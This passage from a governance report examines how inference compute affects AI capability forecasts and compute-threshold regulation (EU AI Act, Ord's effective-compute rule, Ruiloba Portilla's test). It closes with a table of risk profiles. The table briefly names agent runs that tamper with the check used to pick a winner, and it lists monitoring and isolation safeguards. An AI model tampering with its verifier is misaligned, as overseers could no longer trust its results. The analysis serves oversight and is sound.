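Measuring how performance rises with spending, then extrapolating, would be cheaper than testing at every budget. Tillman accepts that curves from smaller tasks might reveal a model's limits, and AISI is developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown also proposes such curves, along with preparedness frameworks that account for realistic high-compute use. The forecasts will be least reliable where a model makes no visible progress until it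 suddenly succeeds.

High costs give some protection for now. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that steady gains from test-time compute had required exponentially rising spending. An early version of o3 used about $3,000 of compute on a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. Ord expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take five years. A later estimate, based on different tests, is that costs fall 73-fold a year, and at that rate the same reduction would take about 19 months. A dangerous ability that only a rich organization can afford today may therefore become cheap before the next round of regulation.

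### Rules tied to training compute

Several laws and proposals decide which models to regulate by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argued that spending on inference, the computation a model uses while answering, could break this approach. Ord's rule of thumb, in orders of magnitude, is

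effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute.

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations falls below both thresholds. With 10,000 times the usual inference, it would perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸, which is above both. Adding inference to the threshold would not be simple, because the current rules cover dangerous objects and a rule that counted inference would have to cover dangerous uses. Redwood Research's distinction between harder thinking and larger tasks raises another difficulty, since a limit on inference would also apply to a large, harmless project such as writing a compiler. Ord suggested a lower training threshold for models that developers have specifically trained to benefit from heavy inference.

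Some consequences would help regulators. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, a developer can run only 1% as many copies on the day of release. Stolen or openly published weights would also be less dangerous, because whoever uses them has to pay for the inference.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's argument against public benchmark results. Models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget, and gains levelled off in every half-year of releases. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two token counts differ by about 1.2.

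Either value supports Ord's exchange rate, since a factor of 0.7 implies that 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference replace one of training. The disagreement is about how far inference can replace training. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful because of the plateaus, but notes that the largest useful budget has generally grown. The data are limited, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, so it doesn't show whether selection could take a small model past the plateau.

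Ord's other concern is inference used during training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned through the repeated cycle of tree search and training that DeepSeek tried without success for R1. The final network had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, and even the lower rating is about that of a human professional. If the same cycle worked for language models, a company could greatly improve a model internally before regulators learned of it. Ord reads the AI Act's threshold as requiring oversight only at deployment, so he favours requiring companies to disclose the abilities of their internal models. Ruiloba Portilla considers this concern harder to dismiss, since falling inference costs make the cycle cheaper, but no one can tell from public data whether any company uses it.

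### Risk profiles

A training threshold applies equally to a model that answers once, one that works in a loop for a week, and one whose answer is the best of 1,000 attempts. Safeguards can be more specific, because these systems fail at different points.

| System | Where errors enter | When harm occurs | What people can inspect | Which safeguards fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-heavy, such as best-of-n | The verifier's mistakes, and wrong predictions of what the chosen candidate will do | After the choice, when the winner takes effect | All finished candidates, including the rejected ones | A separate check on the winner, a limit on redrawing after a rejection, and tests with as many samples as users can draw |
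| Feedback-heavy, such as a single agent loop | Misleading tool results, wrong notes about the world, and drift away from the instruction | During the work, possibly from the first action | Each action and its result, but seldom a complete plan in advance | Narrow permissions, live monitoring, approval for irreversible actions, and long test runs |
| Combined, such as several agent runs with one winner | Any of these, plus runs that tamper with the check used to choose among them | During any run that isn't isolated, and again when the winner takes effect | The logs and finished work of every run | Isolated copies, tests the agents can't edit, review before anything leaves a copy, and tests of the whole system at its full budget |
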